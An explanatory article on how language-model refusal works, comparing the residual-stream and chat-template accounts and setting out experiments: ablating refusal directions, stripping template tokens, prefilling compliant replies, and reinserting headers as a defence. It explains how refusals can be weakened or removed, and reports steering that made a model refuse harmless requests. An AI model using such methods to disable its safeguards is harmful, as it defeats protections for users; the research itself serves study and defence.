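# Whether a language model's refusal is decided in its residual stream or at its chat-template tokens, and how to test it

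## Chat templates, the residual stream and three hypotheses about refusal

A chat model is a language model trained further to hold a conversation and follow a user's requests. Developers also train it to turn down some requests, mostly for help with something harmful, which researchers call refusal. A refusal opens with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Anyone who wants to strengthen refusal, audit it or predict when it will fail has to know what inside the model produces it.

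In the two dominant accounts of refusal, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, attributed it to one direction in the model's internal activations, while Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, argued that it relies on the fixed formatting text between the user's request and the model's reply. Whether the decision sits in the residual stream or at the template tokens is a badly posed question, although the two accounts seem to give rival answers to it. The quickest way to see why is to follow one short request into a model.

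### One request, token by token

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and a few special markers, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. When a person types a question into a chat window, the software adds a *chat template*, the fixed text and special tokens that mark who is speaking and where each turn begins and ends. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the template for Llama 3, a family of downloadable models that refusal researchers often use. Its example question, "What is France's capital?", reaches the model as sixteen tokens, including those from the template.

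| Position | Token | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker that starts the text | template, before the request |
| 2 | marker that opens a role header | template, before the request |
| 3 | the role name "user" | template, before the request |
| 4 | marker that closes a role header | template, before the request |
| 5 | two newlines | template, before the request |
| 6 | "What" | request |
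| 7 | "is" | request |
| 8 | "France" | request |
| 9 | "'s" | request |
| 10 | "capital" | request |
| 11 | "?" | request: **instruction-end position** |
| 12 | marker that ends the turn | **template region** |
| 13 | marker that opens a role header | template region |
| 14 | the role name "assistant" | template region |
| 15 | marker that closes a role header | template region |
| 16 | two newlines | template region: **prompt-end position** |

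Each special marker in the Llama 3 format is a single token with its own ID. PyTorch's documentation lists 128000 for the marker that starts the text and 128009 for the marker that ends a turn. Meta notes that the newlines are also part of the format. The tokenizer encodes each pair of newlines as one token.

The *instruction-end position* is the last token of the user's request, here the question mark. The *template region* is the run of template tokens between the end of the request and the first token of the reply, and the *prompt-end position* is the last token in that run. Leong and colleagues also use the term "template region", while Arditi and colleagues call these tokens "post-instruction tokens". In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare the instruction-end position, which they write as t_inst, with the prompt-end position, which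 they write as t_post-inst.

Absolute position numbers are of little use for comparing prompts, because requests differ in length and a system message (developer instructions placed before the user's turn) shifts everything after it to the right. Experimenters therefore count template positions backwards from the end of the prompt, with −1 for the last token and −2 for the one before it. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), an automated method for finding refusal directions, reads activations at positions −5 to −1, which on Llama 3 are exactly the template region.

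Formatting differences can make a comparison invalid. The template tokens in this region differ between model families. Google's Gemma has the role name "model" where Llama 3 has "assistant", and Llama 2 closes the request with a bracketed tag and no role name. The prompt can also end at a different token. In an example from Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library adds the header for the assistant's turn only when the programmer switches an option on. If one team leaves the corresponding header off a Llama 3 prompt and another includes it, the first team's "last token" is the end-of-turn marker at position 12, four places before the second team's.

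### From the request to the first word of the reply

Inside the model every token has a vector of numbers, which starts out as the token's embedding (a vector that the model looks up from the token's number alone). The model's layers then add to that vector one after another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the *residual stream* and treat it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and each layer reads from it and writes its result back by addition. With $x_i^{(l)}$ for the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, the update is

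$$x_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m_i^{(l)}$ the output of its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. (The formula leaves out normalisation steps.) The MLP works on each position separately. Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between positions: a head reads from the streams at some positions and writes to the stream at another. Applying the update repeatedly from the embedding $e(t_i)$ gives

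$$x_i^{(l)} = e(t_i) + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a_i^{(k)} + m_i^{(k)}\right)$$

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the prompt-end position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to pick the first token of the reply. The other fifteen positions therefore affect the first token only through information that attention has carried from them to position 16. The model then appends this token as position 17 and repeats the procedure, so a reply that opens with "I" can still become either a refusal or an answer at later positions.

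Attention in these models is causal, so position $i$ can read only from positions 1 to $i$. Leong and colleagues leave the opening part of the template out of their analysis for this reason. Positions 1 to 5 come before the request, so their activations are the same at every layer whether the user asks about France or explosives. Positions 12 to 16 come after the request, so attention can add information about it from earlier layers to their residual streams.

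The instruction-end position, position 11, can also attend to the whole request. But it comes before the end-of-turn marker, so the user's message could still continue and no reply is due yet. A difference between activations at positions 11 and 16 therefore cannot come from a difference in access to the request. It has to come from the template tokens after position 11 or from the extra processing they make possible.

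The template region has a further property that makes it convenient for experiments. Its tokens, and so its embeddings, are the same for every request. Subtract the activations for request $q$ from those for request $p$ at a template position and the embedding drops out:

$$x_i^{(l)}(p) - x_i^{(l)}(q) = \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a_i^{(k)}(p) - a_i^{(k)}(q) + m_i^{(k)}(p) - m_i^{(k)}(q)\right)$$

All of that difference entered through attention from the request, either directly or through another template position, before MLPs reworked it. This isn't guaranteed at the instruction-end position, where the embeddings can differ before the first layer runs because one request ends in a question mark and another in a noun. According to Siu and colleagues, activations in the template region also pick up less of the request's particular concepts and line up with the model's preparation for the first token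 of the reply, which is a related reason to read activations there.

### Why "residual stream or template tokens" is not a clean choice

If the end-of-turn marker at position 12 causes a refusal, it does so only through activations. Its token ID selects an embedding, which starts the residual stream at that position. Attention heads at later positions read from that stream and write to their own, and the effect eventually reaches position 16, where it raises the probability of "I cannot". The claim that template tokens decide refusal is therefore a claim about the residual streams at template positions.

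The claim that the residual stream decides refusal excludes almost nothing. Whatever one layer passes to the next goes through the residual stream, so the claim is true of refusal in the same way as it is true of a model's answer about the capital of France. Finding a direction in the stream that governs refusal does not show that template tokens are unimportant. Arditi and colleagues took their candidate directions from activations in the template region.

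What can vary is the kind of information that matters and the positions at which it has its effect. That leaves three hypotheses.

The *format gate* hypothesis is that the presence or identity of template tokens switches refusal on or off, regardless of what the model represents about the request. A gate cannot be the whole mechanism, because the same template surrounds requests the model refuses and requests it answers, so some other part of the model has to tell them apart. Under this hypothesis, that distinction affects the reply only when the format is right, so a model could represent a request as harmful and still comply because an expected token was missing.

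The *template-position decision* is the hypothesis that attention gathers information about the request into the residual stream at template positions, where the decision whether to refuse forms. On this view, the template tokens' fixed embeddings may help attract the relevant information, but the gathered information determines the decision.

According to the *position-general decision* hypothesis, the representation that decides refusal is also present and effective outside the template region, at the request's own token positions. The template positions may carry it, perhaps most strongly, but the model would still refuse without them.

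### The tools, with their formulas

Most of these experiments need a number that stands for refusal. Reading complete replies is slow, so Arditi and colleagues also use a shortcut at the prompt-end position. They add up the probabilities of the tokens that typically open a refusal, call the total $P$, and take its log-odds:

$$M = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

For Llama 3, the set of opening tokens contains only "I". Siu and colleagues point out that such measures can't distinguish "I can do that!" from "I cannot", because both start with the same token. The measure also covers only the first token of the reply, so full replies have to be checked as well.

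*Difference of means* is the usual way to obtain a direction. The experimenter runs the model on a set of harmful requests $H$ and a set of harmless requests $B$, averages the activations for each at one position and layer, and subtracts:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x_i^{(l)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} x_i^{(l)}(p)$$

The result is the direction in which the two averages differ at that place, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the difference. Researchers usually compute the *refusal direction* in the template region. The *harmfulness direction* is the same subtraction at the instruction-end position. A model with 32 layers and five template positions has 160 candidate refusal directions, and Arditi and colleagues choose one based on how well it works in interventions. They search only template positions, so the direction's location there follows from their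 method and isn't evidence about where refusal forms.

The subtraction has two limitations that bear on the hypotheses. If the model refuses every request in $H$ and answers every one in $B$, the direction mixes the harmfulness of the request with the model's upcoming refusal. Separating the two requires harmful requests that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses. The subtraction also cancels whatever the template contributes equally to every request, so a refusal direction computed under a single template cannot reveal a format gate, however strong.

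*Activation addition* pushes the model along a direction while it runs:

$$x_i^{(l)} \leftarrow x_i^{(l)} + \alpha\, r^{(l)}$$

$\alpha$ scales the added vector. If adding the vector makes the model refuse harmless requests more often, the vector is sufficient to produce refusal under those conditions. Arditi and colleagues add it at one layer and at all token positions, with $\alpha = 1$. To learn about the role of position, an experimenter has to restrict the set of positions $i$, for example to the request alone.

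*Directional ablation* removes a direction. With $\hat r$ for the direction scaled to length one,

$$x_i^{(l)} \leftarrow x_i^{(l)} - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} x_i^{(l)}$$

If refusals of harmful requests then disappear, the model needed the component along $\hat r$ to refuse. Arditi and colleagues ablate the direction at every layer and position, so their experiment is a strong test of whether the direction matters but can't show where it matters. Ablation also sets the component to zero, although harmless requests may normally have a nonzero component along the same direction. Siu and colleagues describe a variant that restores this harmless baseline. Activation addition and directional ablation are both forms of *steering*. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a direction that steers refusal may not be the model's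 only representation of refusal, or a complete one. An intervention can also change several features at once and produce the expected behaviour through an unintended mechanism.

*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one that the model really produced on another prompt. The experimenter runs a source prompt $s$ and stores its activations, then runs a destination prompt $d$ while overwriting the activations in some chosen set $S$ with the stored ones:

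$$\text{effect} = M\big(d \text{ with } h_S \leftarrow h_S(s)\big) - M(d)$$

The effect measures how much of the difference between the two prompts that matters for $M$ passes through $S$. Template positions line up across prompts because every prompt has the same ones. Request positions may not line up because requests vary in length, so Leong and colleagues pair each harmful request with a harmless one of equal token length.

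*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of a patch changes what one can conclude from it. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request. Copying activations from a harmless run into the harmful run tests whether the overwritten activations were necessary for the refusal. Copying activations from the harmful run into a harmless run tests whether they are sufficient to produce a refusal. The two tests can disagree. If the activations at the request positions and those at the template positions can each cause a refusal on their own (an OR arrangement), overwriting either set leaves the refusal in place, and an experimenter who ran only that test would conclude that neither matters. Copying either set into a harmless run produces a refusal, which shows that both matter. If refusal instead needs both sets together (an AND arrangement),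 overwriting either one stops the refusal, but copying only one into a harmless run does not produce one.

The layer being patched also matters, because a late activation contains the results of everything upstream of it. A patch at position 16 in a late layer therefore also transfers whatever earlier layers computed at positions 6 to 15. Overwriting the residual stream at the end of the prompt after the final layer replaces the model's prediction of the first response token, so that patch would "succeed" under any theory of refusal.

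A *linear probe* leaves the model untouched. It is a linear classifier that the experimenter trains on stored activations to read off some property, such as whether the request is harmful or whether the model went on to refuse:

$$\hat y = g(W x_i^{(l)} + b)$$

Training sets $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy shows that the property is linearly readable at that position and layer, but not that later layers use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, names this disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of the method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which causal interventions then test.

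### What each hypothesis predicts

The hypotheses predict different test results, which the table lists for each hypothesis in its pure form. The first two tests start from harmful requests that the model normally refuses, and the third starts from harmless requests that it normally answers.

| Test | Format gate | Template-position decision | Position-general decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the template, keep the request | Refusals stop, though the model still represents the request as harmful | Refusals drop, because the positions where the decision forms are missing | Most refusals remain |
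| Replace activations at template positions with those from a harmless request under the same template | Refusals remain, because the format has not changed | Refusals stop | Refusals weaken at most, because the request positions still carry the representation |
| Add a direction at instruction positions only | Refusals appear only with the template in place | Refusals appear only if attention carries the change into the template region | Refusals appear with or without the template |
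| Move a probe for refusal from the template region to instruction positions | No prediction about position | Accuracy falls towards chance | Accuracy holds up |

Removing the template is the easiest test to run, but its results are the hardest to interpret. The format gate and the template-position decision both predict fewer refusals, so a drop is evidence against the position-general decision but doesn't distinguish between the other two. Even that evidence is uncertain, since a chat model may fail to refuse simply because it no longer treats the text as a request. Without its template, the prompt resembles the one in Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation for the base model (the model before chat training), which is a start marker followed by plain text to continue.

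Removing the template tokens also removes the content at their positions, so it can't separate the effects of the two. Replacing activations keeps the tokens and changes only that content. The experimenter has to overwrite the template positions across layers, because after a patch at a single early layer, later attention can copy the removed information from the request again. The prompt-end position in the last layers needs separate treatment for the reason given above.

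When an experimenter adds a direction at instruction positions, the change normally spreads to positions 12 to 16 through attention. If the template is present, a refusal that follows is compatible with all three hypotheses. Two further runs help distinguish them. One repeats the addition without the template. The other keeps the template but holds the activations at positions 12 to 15 at their original values, so that the added direction can reach position 16 only directly from the request.

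Probe transfer is the weakest of the four tests. A probe may fail at a new position because the model stores the same information there along a different direction, and it may succeed by detecting the harmfulness of the request, which usually goes together with refusal. The format gate makes no prediction for this test because it concerns the template's effect, not where the model stores information about the request. It does predict that a harmfulness probe will give the same reading at the end of the instruction, position 11, whether or not a template follows. But causal attention guarantees that result, since position 11 cannot attend to later tokens, so it would not support the format gate.

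A model may also combine mechanisms. The refusal decision could form at the template positions but take effect only when the right template tokens are present, which would make the template a format gate as well. Removing the template or replacing its activations would then reduce refusals, just as it would without the gate. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to replace the template tokens with the same number of different tokens. A gate that depends on token identity would then block refusals, while a decision that only needs positions where information can gather could still form at the substitutes.

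## Changing the template while keeping the request

The easiest way to test the three hypotheses is to give a model the same requests in different formats and count the refusals. This requires control over the exact tokens the model receives, but no access to its activations. The experiment needs both harmful and harmless requests, each with and without the template. Harmful requests alone wouldn't show whether the template makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests in particular or more likely to refuse anything.

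### The two-by-two design

The full design varies whether the request is harmful or harmless and whether the template is present or absent. Every request appears both with and without the template. The refusal rates in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Invented refusal rates | Template present | Template absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
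| Harmless requests | 5% | 3% | 2 points |

The number to report is the interaction, which is how much more the template matters for harmful requests than for harmless ones. In percentage points it is 45 − 2 = 43. Percentages bunch up near 0 and 100, however, so the same calculation should also use log-odds, written $\ell$ here:

$$\big[\ell(0.95)-\ell(0.50)\big]-\big[\ell(0.05)-\ell(0.03)\big] \approx 2.94-0.53 \approx 2.4$$

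Put as odds, the template multiplies the odds of refusal by 19 for harmful requests and by only 1.7 for harmless ones.

If the template tokens instead pushed the model towards refusal regardless of the request, they would multiply the odds of refusal by 19 in both rows. Refusals of harmless requests would then rise from 3% to about 37%, but the rate in the example is 5%, which rules this out. Measuring the effect in percentage points can mislead. The same push would raise refusals by 34 points for harmless requests and by 45 points in the other row, an apparent interaction of 11 points even though the push was identical for every request. In log-odds, the interaction would be zero.

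Borderline harmless requests are more useful for testing whether the template raises the odds of refusal regardless of the request. If the model refuses only one in a thousand harmless requests without the template, multiplying the odds by 19 brings the rate to just under 2%, which an experimenter with a hundred prompts could easily miss. XSTest, a public test set, contains harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

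Sample size matters for the same reason. With 200 requests in each row, the invented rates correspond to only 10 and 6 refusals of harmless requests. Treating the four cells as independent gives the interaction a standard error of about 0.63 and a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 3.7.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) shows that a fixed string can become tied to refusal and lead a model to refuse harmless requests. One of its experiments added "Thank you for asking!", a phrase unrelated to safety, to the start of every response in a safety-training set. Models trained on the altered set refused more harmless requests than models trained on the original. The phrase was part of the response, however, and not part of the template.

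A large interaction between template and request in the log-odds of refusal is evidence against the idea that the template causes refusal by itself. It is consistent with the decision being made at the template positions. It is also consistent with a format gate that only lets an existing distinction between requests take effect, because such a gate changes little for harmless requests.

### Removing the tokens after the request

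Zhao and colleagues observed that models refuse harmful requests far less often when the tokens after the request are removed. In their illustration, Llama 2 may stop refusing a prompt once its bracketed closing tag is gone. This led them to compare activations at the end of the instruction with those at the end of the full prompt.

The result is striking for so small a change, but it covers only the harmful row of the two-by-two table. The deletion also removes the special tokens and their positions at the same time, along with any sign that the user has finished.

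That missing sign is the most serious confound. Without it, the model may continue the text as a document instead of answering, for example by writing a second question or the rest of a forum post. Such output is neither a refusal nor evidence about how the model would decide whether to refuse.

Refusals that persist after the template is removed are also ambiguous. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refuse 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. If a chat model still refuses half of the harmful requests without a template, the refusals may be decided at the request positions, as the position-general hypothesis holds, or the model may have reverted to behavior learned in pretraining. The refusal rate alone can't distinguish the two.

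Refusals are also harder to detect without the template, because the usual shortcuts are reliable only when the output is a reply. A keyword search for "I cannot" counts a rambling continuation as compliance and a story in which a character says "I cannot" as a refusal. The first-token measure has a similar problem on Llama 3, where it checks only for "I", which without the template could just as easily begin the user's next sentence.

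A detector with a third category partly solves the problem. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) sorts outputs into refusals, full responses and non-responses, which neither refuse nor give a substantive answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 harmful requests without a template produce 50 refusals, 10 answers and 40 continuations that don't address the request. The refusal rate is then 50% of all outputs but 83% of replies. If the rate with the template was 95% and every output was a reply, removing the template lowers the rate by 45 points when all outputs are counted, but by only about 12 when non-responses are excluded. Both rates belong in the write-up, since the requests that still get replies may not be typical of the whole set.

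### Putting the header back in the middle of a reply

Adding template tokens avoids some of these problems because the model stays in a conversation throughout. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that inserts the template region, which the paper calls the assistant header, at intervals during a reply.

To test the defence, the researchers write the beginning of a compliant reply for the model. Models that refuse the bare request usually continue complying from there. The behavioural version of the method then copies the conversation, inserts the header into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the system stops the original reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and lets the original reply continue.

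Inserting the header makes the models refuse far more often. After 500 tokens of harmful reply, the unmodified Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four sets of harmful requests. With the header inserted, it refused between 79.2% and 93.6% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 tokens, and the header raised its refusal rate to over 95% even after 500.

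Zhang and colleagues also tested the header on harmless requests. When they inserted it into Gemma 2 9B's replies, the model refused in at most 0.6% of cases on each of seven standard benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and in 6.2% of cases on the harmless XSTest questions. These rates are far too low for the header to be raising refusal regardless of content. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, it raised refusal from 0.4% to 90.8%, which multiplies the odds by roughly 2,500. The same increase in odds on harmless requests would turn a 0.1% chance of refusal into about 70%.

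The effect of the header thus depends on content, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the request from that of the partial reply, because the two were either both harmful or both harmless.

#### What the header probes read

The second version of the method inserts the header without waiting for a refusal, reads the activation at one of the header's tokens and applies a linear probe. The training set consisted of 22,000 harmless replies from two public collections and 11,000 harmful replies from a GPT model that the team had fine-tuned to comply. The team sampled each reply every 25 tokens, up to 500 tokens, which gave about 600,000 examples for training and 60,000 for validation.

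Accuracy on the validation examples exceeded 99.5% across several model families. Probes on the last generated token were less accurate at every layer. On Llama 3.1 8B, a plot of the activations showed harmful and harmless cases mixed at the start of the reply. As the reply went on, the cases separated at the inserted header but became more mixed at the last generated token.

Part of this advantage could come from the header's fixed embeddings, since generated tokens vary between replies. An inserted newline is a good control because it is also constant. On Llama 3.1 8B, header tokens gave clearly better separation than the newline. Even the single token "assistant" did, and it often gave the best separation of all. Constant embeddings therefore don't fully explain the advantage.

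Another doubt is that the harmful and harmless training replies came from different sources, so a probe could score well by recognising the style of the fine-tuned GPT model. Tests on other data make it unlikely that style explains all of the probe's accuracy. The probe also caught harmful replies that Gemma 2 wrote in response to adversarial prompts, cutting the success rate of those prompts from over 50% to 2%. But the probe learned a property of the reply so far, so its high accuracy hundreds of tokens in is weak evidence about where the model decides whether to refuse the original request.

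On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, inserting the header restored refusals less reliably than on most other models, yet the probe still scored near 100%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model retains a strong internal representation of safety that its replies don't express. A more cautious reading is that the model represents the text as harmful, as any competent language model might, but that this representation is only weakly connected to refusal. Either way, the model often failed to refuse even when the right tokens and a readable harm signal were present, so a format gate combined with a representation of harm isn't sufficient for refusal.

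#### Gathering evidence or starting again

Zhang and colleagues describe header tokens as aggregators. In their account, attention gathers signs of harm from across the preceding text at the header, where they trigger a refusal. This is close to the view that refusal is decided at the template positions. They tracked seven internal features linked to refusal in Gemma 2. On one harmful example, these features were almost inactive throughout the harmful reply, then spiked at the inserted header, especially at the role name and the newline after it. The timing fits their explanation, but one example is thin evidence, and the tool that extracted the features was trained on the base model rather than the chat model.

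A simpler explanation is that the header resets the context and need not gather evidence from the reply. A partly written compliant reply creates strong pressure to continue complying. The end-of-turn marker closes that reply and the header opens a new one, which removes the pressure, so the model refuses the harmful request as it would have at the outset. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) provides some support, since overwriting the activation at the start of the reply with an average from harmless prompts also restored refusal to 100%.

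The two accounts can be told apart to some extent with existing results. Adversarial prompts are the best case, because the model has already complied once with a header directly after the request. If a new header did nothing except reset the context, the model would face the same disguised request and should tend to comply again. Inserted headers nevertheless recovered refusals under such prompts, and did so better than training the model to refuse in mid-reply. The later header must have had something extra to work with, most plausibly the harmful text that the model had written since. (Repeated checks every 25 tokens also gave the method many chances to produce a refusal, which weakens the inference a little.)

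The strong readout at the single token "assistant" also favours gathering, since one word without the surrounding markers doesn't make a properly formed new turn. But that result comes from a probe and doesn't measure refusals. A direct test would block attention from the inserted header to the partial reply, leaving only the original request visible. Refusals should persist if the new turn only resets the context, and become less frequent if they depend on evidence the header gathers from the reply. Until someone runs this test, the most reasonable view is that a new turn makes refusal possible again and harmful text already in the reply makes it more likely.

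### Openings that shift refusal without a chat template

Other short strings besides chat templates have this kind of influence. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied how the first few tokens of a reply affect what a base model writes next. In one experiment, they measured refusal in Olmo-3-7B, a base model with published training data, using the 200 unsafe and 250 safe XSTest prompts. They marked the speakers with the plain words "User" and "Assistant" and sampled eight responses to each prompt.

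| Opening of the reply | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Harmful responses to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None fixed | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| "Okay," after a space | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| "Okay," after a full stop and a blank line | 81.9% | 4.3% | 0.2% |

The two "Okay" openings differ only in punctuation and spacing. Changing one to the other raises refusal of unsafe requests by 43.6 percentage points and lowers refusal of safe ones by 4.9. The interaction is 48.5 points, or about 2.8 in log-odds, slightly larger than in the invented example. The model has no chat training and no special template tokens. Ordinary punctuation can therefore produce a large interaction, so finding one in a template experiment can't establish that template tokens have their own role in refusal.

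When the same model's reply opened with "I'm sorry", it refused unsafe requests in all but 7 of about 1,600 responses. It also refused safe requests, including the question about the Python process, which shows that the opening pushed the model toward refusal whether or not the request was safe.

Wang and colleagues attribute these effects to associations in the training data. In Olmo's data, "Okay" at the start of a paragraph typically opens a synthetic reasoning trace, a text in which a model works through a problem before answering. When the response opened this way, the base model wrote about 600 tokens on average and commented on the request first, in one case calling it "a serious and illegal question". When "Okay" followed a space instead, responses were about 140 tokens long and often went straight into an answer. The opening seems to determine what type of document the model writes,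 and some types contain more careful refusals than others.

A retraining experiment tested the explanation causally for mathematics. It replaced "okay" with an arbitrary word, "chicken", in part of the training data. When the reply opened with "Chicken", the retrained model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, almost the same as with "Okay". The experiment didn't measure refusal, so it supports the explanation for refusal only by analogy.

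"Okay" after a paragraph break lowered refusal of unsafe requests on two Qwen3 base models but raised it on Olmo. If openings affect refusal through learned associations, we should expect such differences between models, and a result about one family's template may not hold for another's.

The experiment also shows why non-refusals shouldn't all be counted as compliance. With "Okay" after a space, one response to the Python question only repeated it from the user's point of view. Among responses to unsafe prompts that didn't refuse, the grader labelled 62% as harmful when no opening was fixed, but only 1% when "Okay" followed a paragraph break. The response given to the grader also included the fixed opening, so an opening such as "I'm sorry" may have directly affected the label.

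### Controls for a template change

Removing the template changes many things at once, so the experiment should also include versions of the prompt with smaller changes. Each version keeps the request identical and should be tested with both harmful and harmless requests.

| Prompt version | What it preserves | What continued refusal would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tokens in place of the template region, equal in number | The number of positions after the request | The model needs room to process the request, not particular tokens |
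| The usual template with a wrong role name | Every marker and every position | The usual role name isn't required |
| Another model family's template | The outline of a conversation in which a reply is due | The model's own special tokens aren't required |

The neutral tokens control for token identity, but no token is certain to be neutral. For example, a full stop and a blank line changed Olmo's refusal rate by more than 40 points. An experimenter should therefore try several sets of substitutes, such as newlines, punctuation and unrelated common words, and report the spread, because an average would hide any wide variation among them.

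Replacing the role name "assistant" with "user" in a Llama 3 prompt prompts the model to write the user's next message, so fewer refusals would be unsurprising and give little evidence about a gate. Replacing "assistant" with "model", the name Gemma uses, changes the token but still indicates a reply from the AI. Comparing the two replacements shows whether refusal depends on the exact word or on who speaks next.

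Using Gemma's template with Llama 3 adds token positions as well as changing the tokens. Gemma's markers are single tokens in its own vocabulary, but the Llama 3 tokenizer splits them into several ordinary tokens. A template borrowed from another family in this way therefore needs its own set of neutral tokens of matching length. Plain speaker labels like those in the Olmo experiment are a useful addition because they signal that a reply is due without special markers.

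Harmless requests serve as a control for each version. If the model stops answering them sensibly under a substitute format, a drop in refusals under that format reflects a general breakdown. The result is informative when the model still answers harmless requests normally but stops refusing harmful ones. If this happens with neutral tokens but not with a borrowed template, the model probably needs a sign that a reply is due in order to refuse, whichever tokens provide it. If it happens with every substitute, the model's own template tokens matter, either because they act as a gate or because they are the only places where the model has learned to gather the relevant information.

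These controls vary the prompt of a finished model, so they can't explain how its template tokens gained their influence. Explaining that requires changing the format during training. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They trained small models with and without chat templates, then tested all of them with the standard template.

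## What training attaches to template tokens

Chat models learn to refuse from examples in which the same few template tokens always stand between the request and the refusal. These tokens also precede every helpful answer, so they don't indicate which kind of reply should follow, but they mark where the model must begin one or the other. Training adjusts the weights to make the right first word more probable, and the model predicts that word from the residual stream at the prompt-end position. Ordinary training examples never require a refusal to begin anywhere else. Because the template tokens' embeddings never vary, attention heads can also easily learn to recognise the template region and carry signs of harm to it.

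Training of this kind could cause refusal to be decided at the template tokens, but it doesn't have to. The model applies the same weights at every position, so a weight change that improves the prediction at the end of the prompt also affects how the model processes the request's tokens. Base models refuse about half of harmful requests before any chat training, so chat training could build on an existing tendency to refuse that didn't depend on the template.

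Comparing models before and after training can test whether training attached refusal to the template. If it did, the differences between a base model and its chat version should cluster at template tokens, and further training that uses the template should disturb refusal more than further training that doesn't.

### Where a chat model differs from its base model

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with a *crosscoder*. This is a small network that learns one shared dictionary of concepts for two models. It reads both models' activations for the same token at the same layer (here layer 13, in the middle) and describes them with a short list of active dictionary entries, which the field calls latents. From that one list it then reconstructs each model's activation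 separately:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}$$

The strength $f_j(x)$ of latent $j$ is the same for both models, but each model has its own direction $d_j$. If a concept matters only to the chat model, the crosscoder has no use for a base direction, and its length should fall to zero. The relative difference in length therefore shows which model a latent belongs to:

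$$\Delta(j)=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

The score is 0.5 when the base and chat directions are equally long, and 1 when the base direction has length zero. Minder and colleagues call a latent *chat-only* if its score is at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

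The usual way of training a crosscoder makes this measure unreliable. It penalises long directions, which can shrink a base direction to nothing even though the base model uses the concept. In one crosscoder trained this way, 3,176 latents appeared to be chat-only, but about two thirds of them also explained the base model's activations. Minder and colleagues therefore trained a second version that limits the number of active latents instead of penalising long directions. In that version, 134 of 73,728 latents appeared to be chat-only, and only one of the 134 also explained the base model's activations.

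About 40% of these latents, or roughly 54, fire mainly on template tokens. Several chat-only latents concern refusal, and they are more than a format gate because they respond to particular kinds of request. One fires on requests for harmful instructions. Another fires on a hostile remark about French people but stays at zero for a question about building a bomb. Three members of the team report in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) that steering with either of two such latents made the chat model refuse to explain how to make cheese, citing safety with one and harmful stereotypes with the other.

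The 40% figure needs some caution because its "template tokens" include the markers before the request, which can't hold any information about the request. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that now activates in new places. And base models have had little chance to learn what the special markers mean, so some of the difference at those tokens may come from unfamiliarity. When Minder and colleagues repeated the work on Llama 3, where some markers have very different embeddings, they replaced several of them with ordinary tokens such as a run of hash signs.

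The crosscoder may overrepresent latents that fire on template tokens. According to Dumas and colleagues, crosscoders are biased toward shared latents because one dictionary entry then serves both models, and a chat-only latent must be unusually important or frequent to be learned. Latents that fire on template tokens are likely to meet that bar because those tokens appear in every conversation, so the true share may be lower than 40%. In another team's smaller crosscoder, trained on the same two models without Gemma's template, 1.6% of latents were classed as chat-only, compared with 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' first crosscoder. The missing template may explain the gap, but so may the difference in size.

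### Swapping activations at template tokens

Counting latents doesn't show how much they affect the output, so Minder and colleagues also ran an intervention. They ran the same conversation through both models up to layer 13, combined the chat model's activations at template tokens with the base model's activations everywhere else, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the unmodified chat model's, with zero meaning an exact match.

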